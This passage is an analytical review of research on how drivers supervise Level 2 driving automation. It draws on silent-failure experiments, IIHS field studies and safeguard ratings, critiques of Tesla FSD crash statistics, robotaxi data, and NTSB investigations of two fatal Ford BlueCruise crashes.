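Trust in the car seems to explain much of why some drivers crashed. After the test, the researchers asked people how far they had trusted the car to handle the situation. All 21 who crashed were among the 46 who reported high trust, and none of the 26 who reported low trust crashed. Both groups first looked surprised at about the same moment, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the object, so the high-trust drivers had noticed something just as early, but they steered later. Their median steering response came 1.1 seconds before the object, compared with 1.9 seconds for the low-trust drivers. Nearly all of those who crashed said afterwards that they had expected the car to act, although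 the researchers had told them it might not.

Pipkorn and colleagues compare this to an earlier experiment on cruise control. Some drivers had a version that normally brakes for the car ahead, and others had a version that only holds a set speed. When the first version failed without warning, its users braked later than the others did, presumably because they were waiting for the car to brake. After watching a car cope for half an hour, it is natural to expect it to keep coping, but a Level 2 driver has to disregard that experience.

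Drivers rated their trust after they had crashed or avoided crashing, and someone who has just hit a garbage bag may decide that he must have trusted the car. Pipkorn and colleagues therefore treat the link between trust and crashing as an association. All 76 drivers used automation, so we cannot tell how many would have hit the object while driving manually. With a sample this small, the true crash rate in this situation could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 39%.

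### What eye and hand monitoring can miss

Driver monitoring usually checks whether a person's eyes are on the road or hands are on the wheel. In the Volvo experiments, reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but some still crashed. Nearly every driver who hit the object would have passed a check based only on gaze direction.

Drivers who had to keep their hands on the wheel did not steer earlier or crash less often either. Of these 30 drivers, 9 crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who did not have to (26%). With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but a hands-on rule clearly does not solve the problem.

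A camera might do better if it tracked the driver over the whole trip. Tivesten and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction*, looked for warning signs in the half hour before the conflict, using data from 54 of the drivers. They found three: looking at the road ahead too little, staring too fixedly at the center of the road, and responding slowly to reminders. The first was the most common and applied to about 70% of those who crashed. Staring is harder to detect, because a simple monitoring system would give a perfect score to a driver who stares straight ahead.

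Keeping hands on the wheel matters more when the steering fails. Hussain, Large and Harvey (2025) tested a silent failure at Level 2 in which the car began to drift out of its lane. Drivers first steered after an average of 3.7 seconds with their hands on the wheel and 8.5 seconds with their hands off. Every hands-on driver responded before the car crossed the lane boundary. This need not contradict the Volvo result, because a driver holding the wheel may feel a steering fault, but the wheel feels normal when the car is heading straight for a garbage bag. A rule requiring hands on the wheel therefore protects against some silent failures but does little about others.

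*Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and Sheppard, 2020) found that how quickly drivers responded to a steering failure depended on how severe it was and how mentally busy they were. In the simulator experiment reported in *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers' responses and glance patterns* (Louw, Kuo and colleagues, 2019), people who were busy with another task responded more slowly to a lane-keeping failure and strayed from their lane more.

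### A curve that the car cannot take

German courts often ask an expert whether a driver could have avoided a crash, and the experts use reaction times from manual driving. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, Paula, Bauder and colleagues (2023) examined whether those times also suit Level 2 driving. They drove a Volkswagen and a Tesla along a winding road and recorded how the cars ran wide in tight bends, then reproduced this in a simulator for 32 drivers aged 24 to 46.

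The cause is a limit on how hard the system may steer. International rules cap the sideways acceleration at 3 m/s². A car going around a bend of radius *r* at speed *v* needs a sideways acceleration of *v*²/*r*. The bend in the simulator had a radius of 190 meters, so the fastest speed at which the system could hold the lane was

*v* = √(3 × 190) ≈ 23.9 m/s, or about 86 km/h.

At any higher speed, the car drifts across the center line even though every part of it is working as designed. The system has handled earlier bends, so the driver has little reason to expect it to fail on this one.

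One person steered through the bend himself. The other 31 ended up in the oncoming lane, with another vehicle 2.75 seconds away. They said they realized they needed to act when the car was close to the line or crossing it. The car displayed a warning 0.35 seconds after crossing the line, too late to help. Steering reaction times ranged from 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, whereas experts normally assume 0.6 to 1.2 seconds for a surprised driver in an emergency. Part of the difference was the time people needed to get their hands back to the wheel.

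A driver who left the lane would not necessarily crash, since even the slowest of these reactions left about a second to begin moving back. But an expert who assumed a reaction time of 0.6 seconds would think the driver had up to 1.1 seconds more than she did, and a car at 86 km/h travels 27 meters in that time.

### Seeing the hazard and waiting

The newest experiments mostly support the Volvo finding that drivers see hazards but respond late. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, Lee, Gonçalves and colleagues (2026) had 48 people drive through a simulated town at 30 mph, sometimes manually and sometimes supervising with their hands off the wheel. Eye-tracking glasses recorded when they first looked at each hazard. When supervising, they looked at the hazards about as early as when driving manually, and in one case earlier. But they acted later in all three situations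 that would have led to a crash.

| Hazard | First action when driving manually | First action when supervising | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian from the left | 0.58 s before stepping out | 0.39 s after | 0.97 s |
| Pedestrian from the right | 0.02 s after stepping out | 0.66 s after | 0.64 s |
| Oncoming car | 1.64 s before turning across | 0.59 s before | 1.05 s |

Manual drivers tended to slow down for a pedestrian who might step out, while supervisors tended to wait until the pedestrian did. At 30 mph, a car covers about 13 meters in each second of waiting. Supervisors were also less likely than manual drivers to react to pedestrians who came toward the road and then stopped.

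Misplaced trust cannot easily explain this delay, because Lee and colleagues had told all participants that the automation could not detect or respond to any hazard. Paula and colleagues cite an estimate that moving the hands back to the wheel takes around 0.3 seconds, which would account for only part of the delay. Perhaps a manual driver can ease off the accelerator without deliberating, while a supervisor has to decide to switch the system off. If so, supervising a car involves some delay however well the driver understands it.

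Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, exposed 48 drivers to six silent failures each, involving hazards such as a pedestrian emerging from behind a parked car. In 32 of the 218 events they analyzed (15%), the driver never took over. The drivers were young and experienced, and had already practiced on one silent failure. They missed hazards more often at night and when something initially hid the hazard from view.

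Some of the other 85% would probably have ended in a crash. The simulator paused and recorded a success as soon as the driver steered or braked, and the average takeover came only 1.1 seconds before the collision. At 50 km/h, a car travels 15 meters in 1.1 seconds and needs about 14 to stop under hard braking.

### Remedies that researchers have tried or proposed

**Explaining the limits.** The Volvo drivers had received clear instructions, and at least 12 of the 60 who had classroom training still crashed. Paula and colleagues gave half of their drivers an information sheet based on real car manuals. It explained, among other things, how to override the emergency brake if it came on for no reason, which requires pressing the accelerator. When this happened in the simulator, with a truck following behind, only 7 of the 32 drivers managed it, so at least 9 of the 16 who had read the instructions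 failed. (This failure was not silent. The car sounded a collision alarm, which made pressing the accelerator seem even more wrong.)

Knowing a system's limits might help more when drivers also have practice with it. Paula and colleagues cite one study in which drivers who knew the limits and had experience with the system braked about as quickly as manual drivers. Macquarie University's *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* notes that pilots retrain in simulators and get certified when new automation arrives, and may have several minutes to diagnose a problem. Drivers have only seconds, and nobody requires them to train. In a survey by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, 90% of respondents regularly used partial automation without knowing or understanding the limits in the manual.

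**Showing what the car detects.** If the car draws a box around every object it detects, drivers can see that it has missed a pedestrian who has no box. Wang and colleagues projected such boxes onto the windshield for some drivers, the car's planned path for others, and both for a third group. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation, and the planned path increased their trust. But none of the displays had a significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. More aware drivers did take over more often, so the boxes may help indirectly. With only 12 drivers per display, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The increase in trust is worrying given the Volvo results, because the car had failed to detect the hazard in every event.

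**Sharing the steering.** In most Level 2 cars, the automation steers until the driver overrides it. In an alternative design, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel continuously, so the driver can feel where the car is steering and correct it gently. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared the two designs with 24 drivers in a simulator. The car repeatedly overtook slower traffic at 50 km/h, and once in every automated trial it steered toward a motorcyclist it had failed to detect. With shared steering, drivers reacted faster and kept a larger time margin before a collision.

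Reaction time improved greatly, but the researchers detected the driver's response differently in the two designs, which may account for some of the improvement. The gain in time to collision does not have that problem, but it was modest, about a third of a standard deviation. George and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They also found that drivers felt more in control in the trials where they reacted later, so a driver's sense of control is a poor guide to how well she is supervising.

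De Winter and others at Delft University of Technology tested a more radical design with 91 drivers in a simulator. The person drives, and the automation takes over only when an eye tracker detects that the driver is distracted. Nobody has to watch a machine for hours, but the design gives up most of the convenience people pay for.

The most obvious remedy is to warn the driver when the automation fails. Pipkorn and colleagues expect that a warning in their test would have made drivers respond earlier, but they left this for future experiments. However, a car can only warn of dangers it detects. The garbage bag is a problem because the sensors miss it, and a car that could reliably warn of it could usually brake for it too.

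### What a half-hour experiment cannot show

Like the takeover experiments, these experiments staged failures far more often than a good car would produce them. Drivers in George's experiment met one in every automated trial, and those in Lee's met a possible hazard about once a minute. Even the Gothenburg drivers waited only 30 minutes for the failure, and they had a researcher in the back seat. An owner whose car has gone four months without a failure is probably less ready for one than these drivers were.

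Owners also have an advantage over these volunteers. Someone who drives the same route every day may learn that her car handles one junction badly and take over before she gets there. The Volvo drivers had only half an hour's experience with their car. Short experiments could therefore underestimate how well owners catch familiar failures and overestimate how well they catch new ones.

Bainbridge's argument about lost skill is even harder to test in a 30-minute experiment, because skills like braking take longer than that to fade. None of the 2025 and 2026 experiments on silent failures compared a car that fails often with one that fails rarely. They confirm that people respond late or not at all, but her prediction that supervisors get worse as automation gets better is still supported mainly by older research and reasoning.

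Testing directly how well drivers catch these failures would take a huge amount of driving. If a car makes a dangerous error without warning the driver once every 100,000 km, researchers would need about 10 million km of driving to observe 100 such errors. A thousand owners, each driving 15,000 km a year, would take eight months to drive that far.

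## How drivers supervise on real roads

Field studies have followed far fewer cars than that. A few dozen people driving for a month will encounter hardly any dangerous failures, so these studies can show whether drivers keep watching the road, but not how many errors they catch. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by US car insurers, ran two of these studies with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published the results in 2024.

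### A month with partial automation

In one study, 29 volunteers each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system steers and controls the speed, but the driver must keep their hands on the wheel. On highways, people ate, groomed themselves and used electronic devices more often with the system on than with it off, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). This was true whether they used Pilot Assist a lot or hardly at all.

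Volvo updated the software twice during the three years of the study, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups. The two groups who drove before Volvo updated the attention reminders were more distracted in the second half of the month than in the first. The group who drove after that update did not become more distracted, but they were distracted for more than 30% of the time they used the system. The new reminders may have prevented an increase, but the researchers had also recruited only frequent highway drivers for this group, and Ian Reagan, who led the study, said they could not be sure the software explained the differences.

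The volunteers also chose when to turn Pilot Assist on. If they saved it for straight, empty stretches, they might have done other things there anyway, so automation may not have caused all of the extra distraction. But a supervisor who is busy with something else is less ready to intervene, whatever the cause. If a silent failure is equally likely at any moment, drivers like those in the last group would be doing something else about three times in ten when it happened.

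The other study gave a 2020 Tesla Model 3 to 14 people who had never used partial automation. Tesla's Autopilot at the time measured attention only with a sensor in the steering wheel. In a little over 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers set off 3,858 warnings, about one every three miles. They had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of these, so the sensor was a crude measure of attention.

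Drivers usually responded to reminders within about three seconds, and fewer than 2% of reminders escalated to more forceful warnings. The rate of escalations fell by 64% from the first week to the fourth, but this doesn't show that drivers became better supervisors. The rate of first reminders rose by 26% over the same period. Drivers also spent more of the time from 10 seconds before each reminder to 10 seconds after it looking away from the road, doing other things or driving with both hands off the wheel. They had learned how the reminders worked, and some fitted their distractions between them.

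Autopilot locked drivers out for the rest of the trip 16 times, and one driver accounted for 12 of those. Ten of the 14 drivers were never locked out. It seems fair to blame someone who repeatedly ignores escalating alarms. It seems less fair to blame drivers for gradually relaxing over a month, because so many of the volunteers did this that a manufacturer should expect it from its customers.

Teslas now also monitor the driver with a camera in the cabin. *Article 39*, Tesla's safety case for European approval of FSD, covers 513 million lane changes in North America. In 2.5% of them, the monitoring system had warned the driver during the previous 7 seconds. Tesla took this as a sign of "high driver attentiveness" and used it to support a request to let the car start lane changes even after such a warning.

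Still, 2.5% is almost 13 million lane changes. The figure counts only warnings, so it leaves out inattention that the camera missed. The AgeLab drivers set off fewer escalated warnings even as they paid less attention, so a low warning rate is weak evidence of good supervision.

### Shared steering and better safeguards

Some cars stop steering as soon as the driver turns the wheel, which may discourage people from intervening. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. The Ford and Nissan systems in the survey kept assisting while drivers adjusted the car's position in the lane, whereas the GM and Tesla systems stopped centering the car when the driver steered.

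The owners watched videos, filmed from the driver's viewpoint, of a car overtaking a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. The share who said they would stay hands-off was 40% lower among owners of the shared-steering systems than among the other owners. When the pickup had been weaving in and out of its lane, the share was 48% lower. These differences are relative, so if 50% of the other owners would have stayed hands-off, 40% lower would mean 30% of the shared-steering owners. On an empty road, the two groups gave similar answers about what they would do with their hands.

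Alexandra Mueller, who led the survey, suggests that people hesitate to steer when they know they'll have to turn the system back on each time. This might also explain why the supervisors in Lee and colleagues' simulator acted later than manual drivers, even though they knew the car would not respond to any hazard.

The survey asked people what they would do, and people do not always behave as they predict. Ford and Nissan buyers may differ from GM and Tesla buyers in other ways. But each group included one brand with a hands-free system and one that required hands on the wheel, so a habit of hands-free driving does not easily explain the result. Most owners believed that their car allowed shared steering, whether or not it did. Their answers fit the car's actual behavior more closely than they fit this belief, which suggests that the owners had picked up habits from using the system.

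IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) also rated the safeguards in 14 partial automation systems. It rated one system, Lexus Teammate, "acceptable", two "marginal" and 11 "poor", including those from Ford, Tesla and Volvo.

| Safeguard | Main requirements | Systems that met all of them |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detect whether eyes are on the road and hands are ready | 0 of 14 |
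| Attention reminders | Two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | 4 of 14 |
| Emergency procedure | Slow down within 35 seconds, call for help, lock the driver out | 1 of 14 |
| Safety features | Require seat belts, automatic emergency braking and lane departure prevention | 3 of 14 |

Each kind of safeguard performed well in at least one system, so the other manufacturers could have done better with existing technology. That weakens a manufacturer's case for blaming only the driver when the driver's attention lapsed for half a minute and the car did little about it.

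Even a system that met every requirement would mainly catch long lapses. At 110 km/h, a car travels about 300 meters in the 10 seconds that IIHS allows before alerts must begin. Drivers in the Volvo track experiments had to brake within about 1.7 seconds of the object reappearing. In the invented example, Ruth looked away for only two seconds, so a reminder after 10 seconds would not have helped her.

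These ratings are from March 2024, and IIHS tested Tesla software from before a December 2023 recall, so the ratings may not describe today's cars. IIHS (2026) announced no newer safeguard ratings between mid-May and the end of October.

### Whether supervised automation prevents crashes

IIHS (2024) found little evidence that partial automation makes driving safer, though it could do so even with a distracted supervisor if the software makes fewer mistakes than a person driving alone. IIHS's sister organization, the Highway Loss Data Institute, had earlier compared insurance claims for Nissan and BMW cars with different equipment. Nissan Rogues with collision warnings and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles, and adding partial automation did not reduce those claims further.

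The BMW results were similar. Cars with collision warnings and emergency braking had 13% fewer of these claims, and cars that also had adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, had 25% fewer. Cars that could also steer themselves showed no statistically significant further reduction. With emergency braking, the person drives and the system monitors for mistakes, the reverse of Level 2. The evidence that this arrangement prevents crashes is much stronger than the evidence that Level 2 supervision does.

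Insurance claims include many low-speed bumps in places where few people use partial automation, and these claims could hide a benefit on highways. So Jessica Cicchino of IIHS examined police-reported crashes in 17 states. Nissan Rogues with warnings, emergency braking and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues with no crash avoidance features, and Rogues with partial automation had 62% fewer. Where Rogues with none of these features would have 100 such crashes, the first group would have 46 and those with partial automation would have 38, so partial automation appears to prevent a further 8.

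But the advantage was just as large on slower roads, where people have little reason to turn the system on, and it was greatest in the dark. Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights, because Nissan sold these in a premium package. The headlights may therefore have prevented some of the crashes that the software seemed to prevent.

Cicchino could not tell whether the automation was on in any particular crash, and the cars were 5 to 11 years old in 2024. Her results are good evidence that the early highway systems did little for safety, but much weaker evidence about software that can drive through a city.

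Tesla knows when its software is on, and its figures look far better. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles, or one per 5.3 million miles. In its European safety case, Tesla compares supervised FSD with people driving Teslas that have features like emergency braking. In North America in 2025, the cars had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD on, depending on the road type.

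#### What else could explain the difference

Tesla's comparison with the average US driver is the easiest to fault. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, the safety engineer Koopman lists more than a dozen problems with an earlier version of the comparison. The average American car is over 12 years old and lacks safety features that new cars have, so almost any new car would compare well with it. Tesla had reported one major collision per 8.9 million miles with FSD and one per 1.5 million for the average driver, which makes FSD look 5.9 times safer. FSD looks 1.8 times safer than manually driven Teslas with modern safety features, which went 5 million miles between major collisions.

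The type of road matters because highways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. According to Tesla, 63% of FSD miles in 2025 were on highways, compared with 46% of the miles that people drove themselves in Teslas with active safety features. Suppose that other roads are three times as dangerous per mile and that FSD has no effect on safety at all. The average risk, taking a highway mile as 1, would then be

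0.63 × 1 + 0.37 × 3 = 1.74 with FSD, and

0.46 × 1 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.08 without it.

Because people used FSD on safer roads, it would appear to prevent about 16% of crashes even if it prevented none. Tesla avoids most of this problem in its European figures by comparing each type of road separately. However, its highway figures for the average US driver are partly guesswork, because US government data did not divide crashes between highways and other roads in the way Tesla needed. Tesla estimated the split from its own manually driven cars.

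Drivers also differ. People who pay for FSD may be older and more experienced, and they may live in places with better roads. Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas reduces this problem but does not remove it. For example, if a cautious 50-year-old commutes with FSD and her teenage son drives the same car manually on Saturday nights, his crashes would count as manual-driving crashes and make FSD look safer by comparison.

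A driver might also turn the software off when sun glare or heavy snow makes it unreliable, so the hardest miles would count as manual driving. Tesla concedes that it did not control for weather, traffic, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and that its results show association, not causation.

Finally, the result depends on what counts as a crash. Tesla mostly counts a collision as major if an airbag or similar device went off, while the national figures also include crashes in which no such device went off but a vehicle was towed. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on at some point in the 5 seconds before it. If a driver took control 8 seconds before hitting a barrier, perhaps because the car had put her in a bad position, Tesla would not count it as an FSD crash. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) uses a 30-second window for its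 own reports. Koopman adds that some of the worst crashes destroy the equipment that would have reported them.

Koopman concludes that Tesla's report shows nothing useful about the practical safety of FSD. That seems right for the comparison with the average driver. The later comparison between Teslas on the same type of road is more informative, and a difference of 40% to 69% would be large even if only half of it were due to the software. But drivers decide when to use the software, and Tesla cannot currently adjust for that. It could learn much more by offering FSD free to a random selection of owners and comparing all their crashes, whether the software was on or off, to those of owners who were not selected.

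Crashes are also increasing as use grows. Teslas with driver assistance on had 950 crashes in which airbags deployed in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, in the newsletter Motorhead (2026). Its author is a critic of Tesla, but he took the counts from NHTSA's reports. He argues that crashes are growing faster than mileage. Part of the reason could be that city driving, which is harder, grew from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year.

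None of these comparisons includes data on whether the driver was watching. IIHS announced in August 2026 that police officers usually fail to note when a driver was talking, texting or fiddling with a phone, so police reports are little help.

### Trained operators

The safety operators who supervise test vehicles respond quickly. Favarò and colleagues analyzed 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers and found average takeover times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds, depending on the manufacturer. In their review, Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds from these data. In the mostly simulated experiments that Zhang and colleagues collected, the average was 2.72 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels about 53 meters in the 1.58 seconds between these two averages.

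Customers can't be expected to take over as quickly as test operators. Test operators know that the software is unfinished, so they expect it to fail, and many regularly practice taking over. Their job also doesn't allow them to read or hold a tablet, as volunteers in the takeover experiments were often doing when the signal came. The operators' times are therefore closer to the best that people can do than to what a tired owner will do.

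The difference between manufacturers is also a reason not to treat operators as one group. A gap of more than two seconds could come from better training, easier situations or differences in when timing starts.

Tesla relies on professional supervisors for part of its European evidence. Its engineering fleet drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries, and Tesla observed no collisions that it attributed to the software. At the rate Tesla reports for its customers in North America, we would expect only 0.15 major collisions over that distance, so the absence of major collisions is weak evidence of safety. The absence of minor collisions is slightly stronger evidence, but the engineers may have prevented some.

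The best evidence that operators prevent crashes is still from Schwall and colleagues, who reported 29 contacts that Waymo's simulations showed would have happened if operators had not taken over. Electrek pointed out that, by late 2025, there was no comparable public figure for the monitors in Tesla's robotaxis.

### Robotaxis with and without a monitor

When Tesla launched its robotaxis in Austin in 2025, a safety monitor sat in the front seat, ready to stop the car. Tesla began removing the monitors on January 22, 2026. Waymo's robotaxis carry passengers with no supervisor on board. These fleets seem to offer a simple test of whether supervision works.

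| Fleet | Monitor on board | Miles | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla, to mid-January 2026 | Yes | About 800,000 | 14 of any severity (17.5 per million miles) |
| Tesla, to September 2026 | No | Nearly 2 million | 24 of any severity (about 12 per million miles) |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | No | 271.3 million | 0.67 injury crashes per million miles |

The first row comes from Fortune (2026), the second from Motorhead and the third from Waymo. Tesla's safety figures were better after the monitors left, but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference, and Tesla had months to improve the software between the two periods.

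The monthly counts can also mislead. Motorhead describes a surge in driverless crashes, with 9 in August and 6 in September after three months with 3 each. Tesla said on July 22 that its driverless cars had covered more than 380,000 miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). About four-fifths of the driverless miles must therefore have come after that date, so crashes per mile probably fell while the monthly count rose. Tesla's claim of "zero notable incidents" is also hard to interpret, because the company had already reported several crashes and evidently did not consider them notable.

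Comparing robotaxis with human drivers has the same problem. Fortune calculated that Tesla's monitored robotaxis crashed about eight times as often as the average American, using an estimate of one crash per 500,000 miles for humans. But people don't report every minor crash, while a robotaxi company has to report many of them. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read 736 crash reports from automated vehicles and judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22% of the crashes to the police. If the same share applied to Tesla's 14 crashes, a reasonable person would have reported about 3. The true number is probably higher, because NHTSA raised its reporting threshold in June 2025, just before the service began.

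After this correction, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per million miles between 2021 and 2024 than people driving in the same areas (1.28 compared with 4.06). Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes through June 2026. The IIHS study is valuable because its researchers do not work for Waymo and used a different method. It also found 81% fewer injury crashes, but nearly half of the Waymo cars in the crashes it counted were empty, so there were fewer people to injure.

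Waymo's record shows that cars with nobody on board to supervise them can be safer than the average human driver. It does not show that a monitor in a Tesla is useless, because the two companies use different software and sensors, and their cars drive in different places. Companies also keep monitors in the cars they trust least, so a fleet with monitors could crash more often than one without them even if the monitors prevented many crashes.

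A fairer test would compare the same software on the same roads with and without a supervisor. Waymo has the data to try this. Of the 89 Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues considered serious enough to report, 64 happened in driverless cars and 25 under supervision. But Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate a crash rate for its supervised cars. Other companies publish little or no mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it impossible to know how often their cars crash. Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report supervised and driverless miles separately.

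A car with nobody in the driver's seat may still have a human supervisor elsewhere. Motorhead found five crashes in which a remote operator was driving a Tesla robotaxi, three of them since Tesla began removing the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself before the operator took control, so the operator did not have to take over in a split second. None of the more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and its rival Zoox describes such a case.

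In September 2026, Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin in the Cybercab, which has no permanently attached steering wheel or pedals (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). A passenger who saw a crash coming could not take over the driving.

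## What crash investigations found about the supervisor's chance to act

Field studies rarely record a dangerous failure, but crash investigators start with one. They can often work out, to a fraction of a second, what the car detected, where the driver was looking and how long an attentive person would have had to react. Their reports are therefore the best evidence of how supervision fails in real traffic, but poor evidence of how often it fails, because nobody investigates a crash that a driver prevented. To use invented numbers, if supervisors caught 990 of every 1,000 dangerous errors, investigators would have 10 crashes to study. They would also have 10 if supervisors caught 90 errors out of 100.

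### How investigators reconstruct the last seconds

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates a small number of US road crashes in depth. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers two crashes from early 2024. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise switched on hit a stopped car at more than 70 mph. Three people died. The investigators drew on several kinds of evidence:

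- The airbag computer stored the car's speed, steering and pedal use for the last 5 seconds.
- The driver monitoring computer stored the direction of the driver's gaze five times a second over the same period, and one photograph of the driver from 2 seconds before impact.
- BlueCruise's own computer should have stored what the camera and radar detected in the last 2 seconds. In one of the crashes it recorded nothing.
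- Data that the cars had already sent to Ford showed when the drivers received alerts to look at the road.
- The wreckage filled some of the gaps. The filament of a light bulb stretches in a crash if it is hot, which is how investigators learned that a brake or parking light on one of the stopped cars had been on.

Time to collision is the distance to an obstacle divided by the speed at which the car is closing on it. Investigators use this calculation to estimate how long a driver could have seen the obstacle. One of the Fords was traveling at 74.7 mph, or about 110 feet per second, with 1,300 feet of clear road ahead, so its driver could have seen the stopped car for about 12 seconds.

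Police could not have done most of this alone. The NTSB needed Ford's help to read the BlueCruise and gaze data, and without that help investigators could not have established that BlueCruise was on. Federal rules do not require carmakers to record such data, so a driver who wants to prove that her car gave no warning may depend on records that the manufacturer chose to keep and that only the manufacturer can read.

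The NTSB ends each investigation by stating a "probable cause", which does not decide anyone's rights or liabilities. It investigates to prevent future crashes, and its regulations describe the investigations as fact-finding with "no adverse parties". Federal law also bars the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages, so a victim's family has to prove its case with other evidence. In both Ford cases, the NTSB named the driver's failure to respond as the probable cause, but it addressed its six new recommendations to Ford and the federal government because they can change the cars.

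### San Antonio: a driver who kept checking the map

On the evening of February 24, 2024, a man was driving a Ford home from San Antonio to Houston with BlueCruise on and his hands off the wheel. The car was doing about 75 mph in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the center lane of Interstate 10. The NTSB could not determine why, but the Honda's driver had about four times Texas's legal limit of alcohol in his blood. A woman driving manually some way ahead of the Ford came upon the Honda suddenly and changed lanes to avoid it. The Ford hit it without braking or swerving, and the Honda's driver died.

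The Ford driver was following directions on the car's center screen to a charging station. The monitoring system alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds and again 8 seconds before the crash. In the last 5 seconds he alternated between the screen and the road, looking at the screen for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds and at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds.

The system gave no alert in those 5 seconds and classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Ford had programmed it to sound an alert only when a driver looked away for 5 straight seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road restarted the count. In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 of every 5 seconds and never hear an alert.

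His last three looks at the screen each lasted less than 2 seconds, the maximum that federal guidelines recommend for in-car devices, and each was shorter than Ruth's glance in the invented example. The danger came from looking away repeatedly. The NTSB calculated that he had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, and that his glances at the road were too short for him to recognize a stopped car.

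The driver had much more time than participants in the experiments, such as Volvo's volunteers, who had about 1.7 seconds. Hard braking from 75 mph takes about 80 meters on a dry road, so he could have started braking more than 9 seconds after the Honda came into view and still stopped in time. Even an attentive driver would have needed some of those 9 seconds to realize that the Honda was stopped, because it is hard to tell from a distance whether a car is moving. But the road was straight and lit, and the NTSB concluded that he had an adequate opportunity to see the danger and at least begin to avoid it.

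He told the police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." According to Ford's notes of a later conversation, he said he had definitely been paying attention to the road. He may have believed it, since someone who looks up every second or two can easily feel that he is keeping watch. The car had also given him no reason to think otherwise, because it issued no further alert after the one 8 seconds before the crash.

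The NTSB attributed his distraction to overreliance on the automation. The two contributing factors it listed were the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and where the Honda had stopped.

### Philadelphia: a drunk driver, probably on her phone

Eight days later, at 3:16 in the morning, a 23-year-old woman was using BlueCruise on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The NTSB estimated her blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per deciliter, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and cannabis may have impaired her further. The car was traveling at about 72 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit.

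A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra and killed both men, one standing outside his car and the other getting out of his.

According to the monitoring data, the woman looked through the windshield for all of the last 5 seconds, and the system classified her as attentive with high confidence. But the photograph taken 2 seconds before impact showed her left hand holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators later had another person sit in the same position in the same model of car and stare at a phone held at the top of the wheel, and the system recorded him as looking at the road.

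Ford's camera faced the driver from the steering column, so it could record her eyes but not what was between them and the road. Any monitor that only estimates gaze direction cannot distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object in that spot. The monitor had alerted her once, 26 seconds before the crash, after she had looked away from the road for at least 5 seconds.

The time she had to act is less certain than in San Antonio. The road curved, and she could have seen the Elantra from at most 524 feet (160 meters) away. The last row of this table uses the same assumption about hard braking as the earlier examples.

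| | At 71 mph | At the 45 mph limit |
|---|---|---|
| Longest possible view of the Elantra | 5.0 s | 7.9 s |
| Distance needed to stop | 73 m | 29 m |
| Time available before braking had to begin | 2.7 s | 6.5 s |

A Hyundai Genesis ahead of the Ford swerved around the stopped cars shortly before the crash. It may have hidden them from the Ford driver for part of those 5 seconds, but BlueCruise's computer kept only the last 2 seconds of data, so the NTSB could not tell. If the Genesis had blocked her view until 3 seconds before impact, even a sober driver at 71 mph would have had only 0.7 seconds to hit the brakes. She might have swerved instead, but the Genesis driver lost control doing that and hit the barriers.

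The NTSB concluded that she had an adequate opportunity to act, partly because an attentive driver travelling at the speed limit would probably have had time to notice the Elantra and at least begin to avoid it. That is a fair standard for a driver who chose to speed through a work zone, but it doesn't show that an attentive driver going 71 mph, as she was, would have saved the two men.

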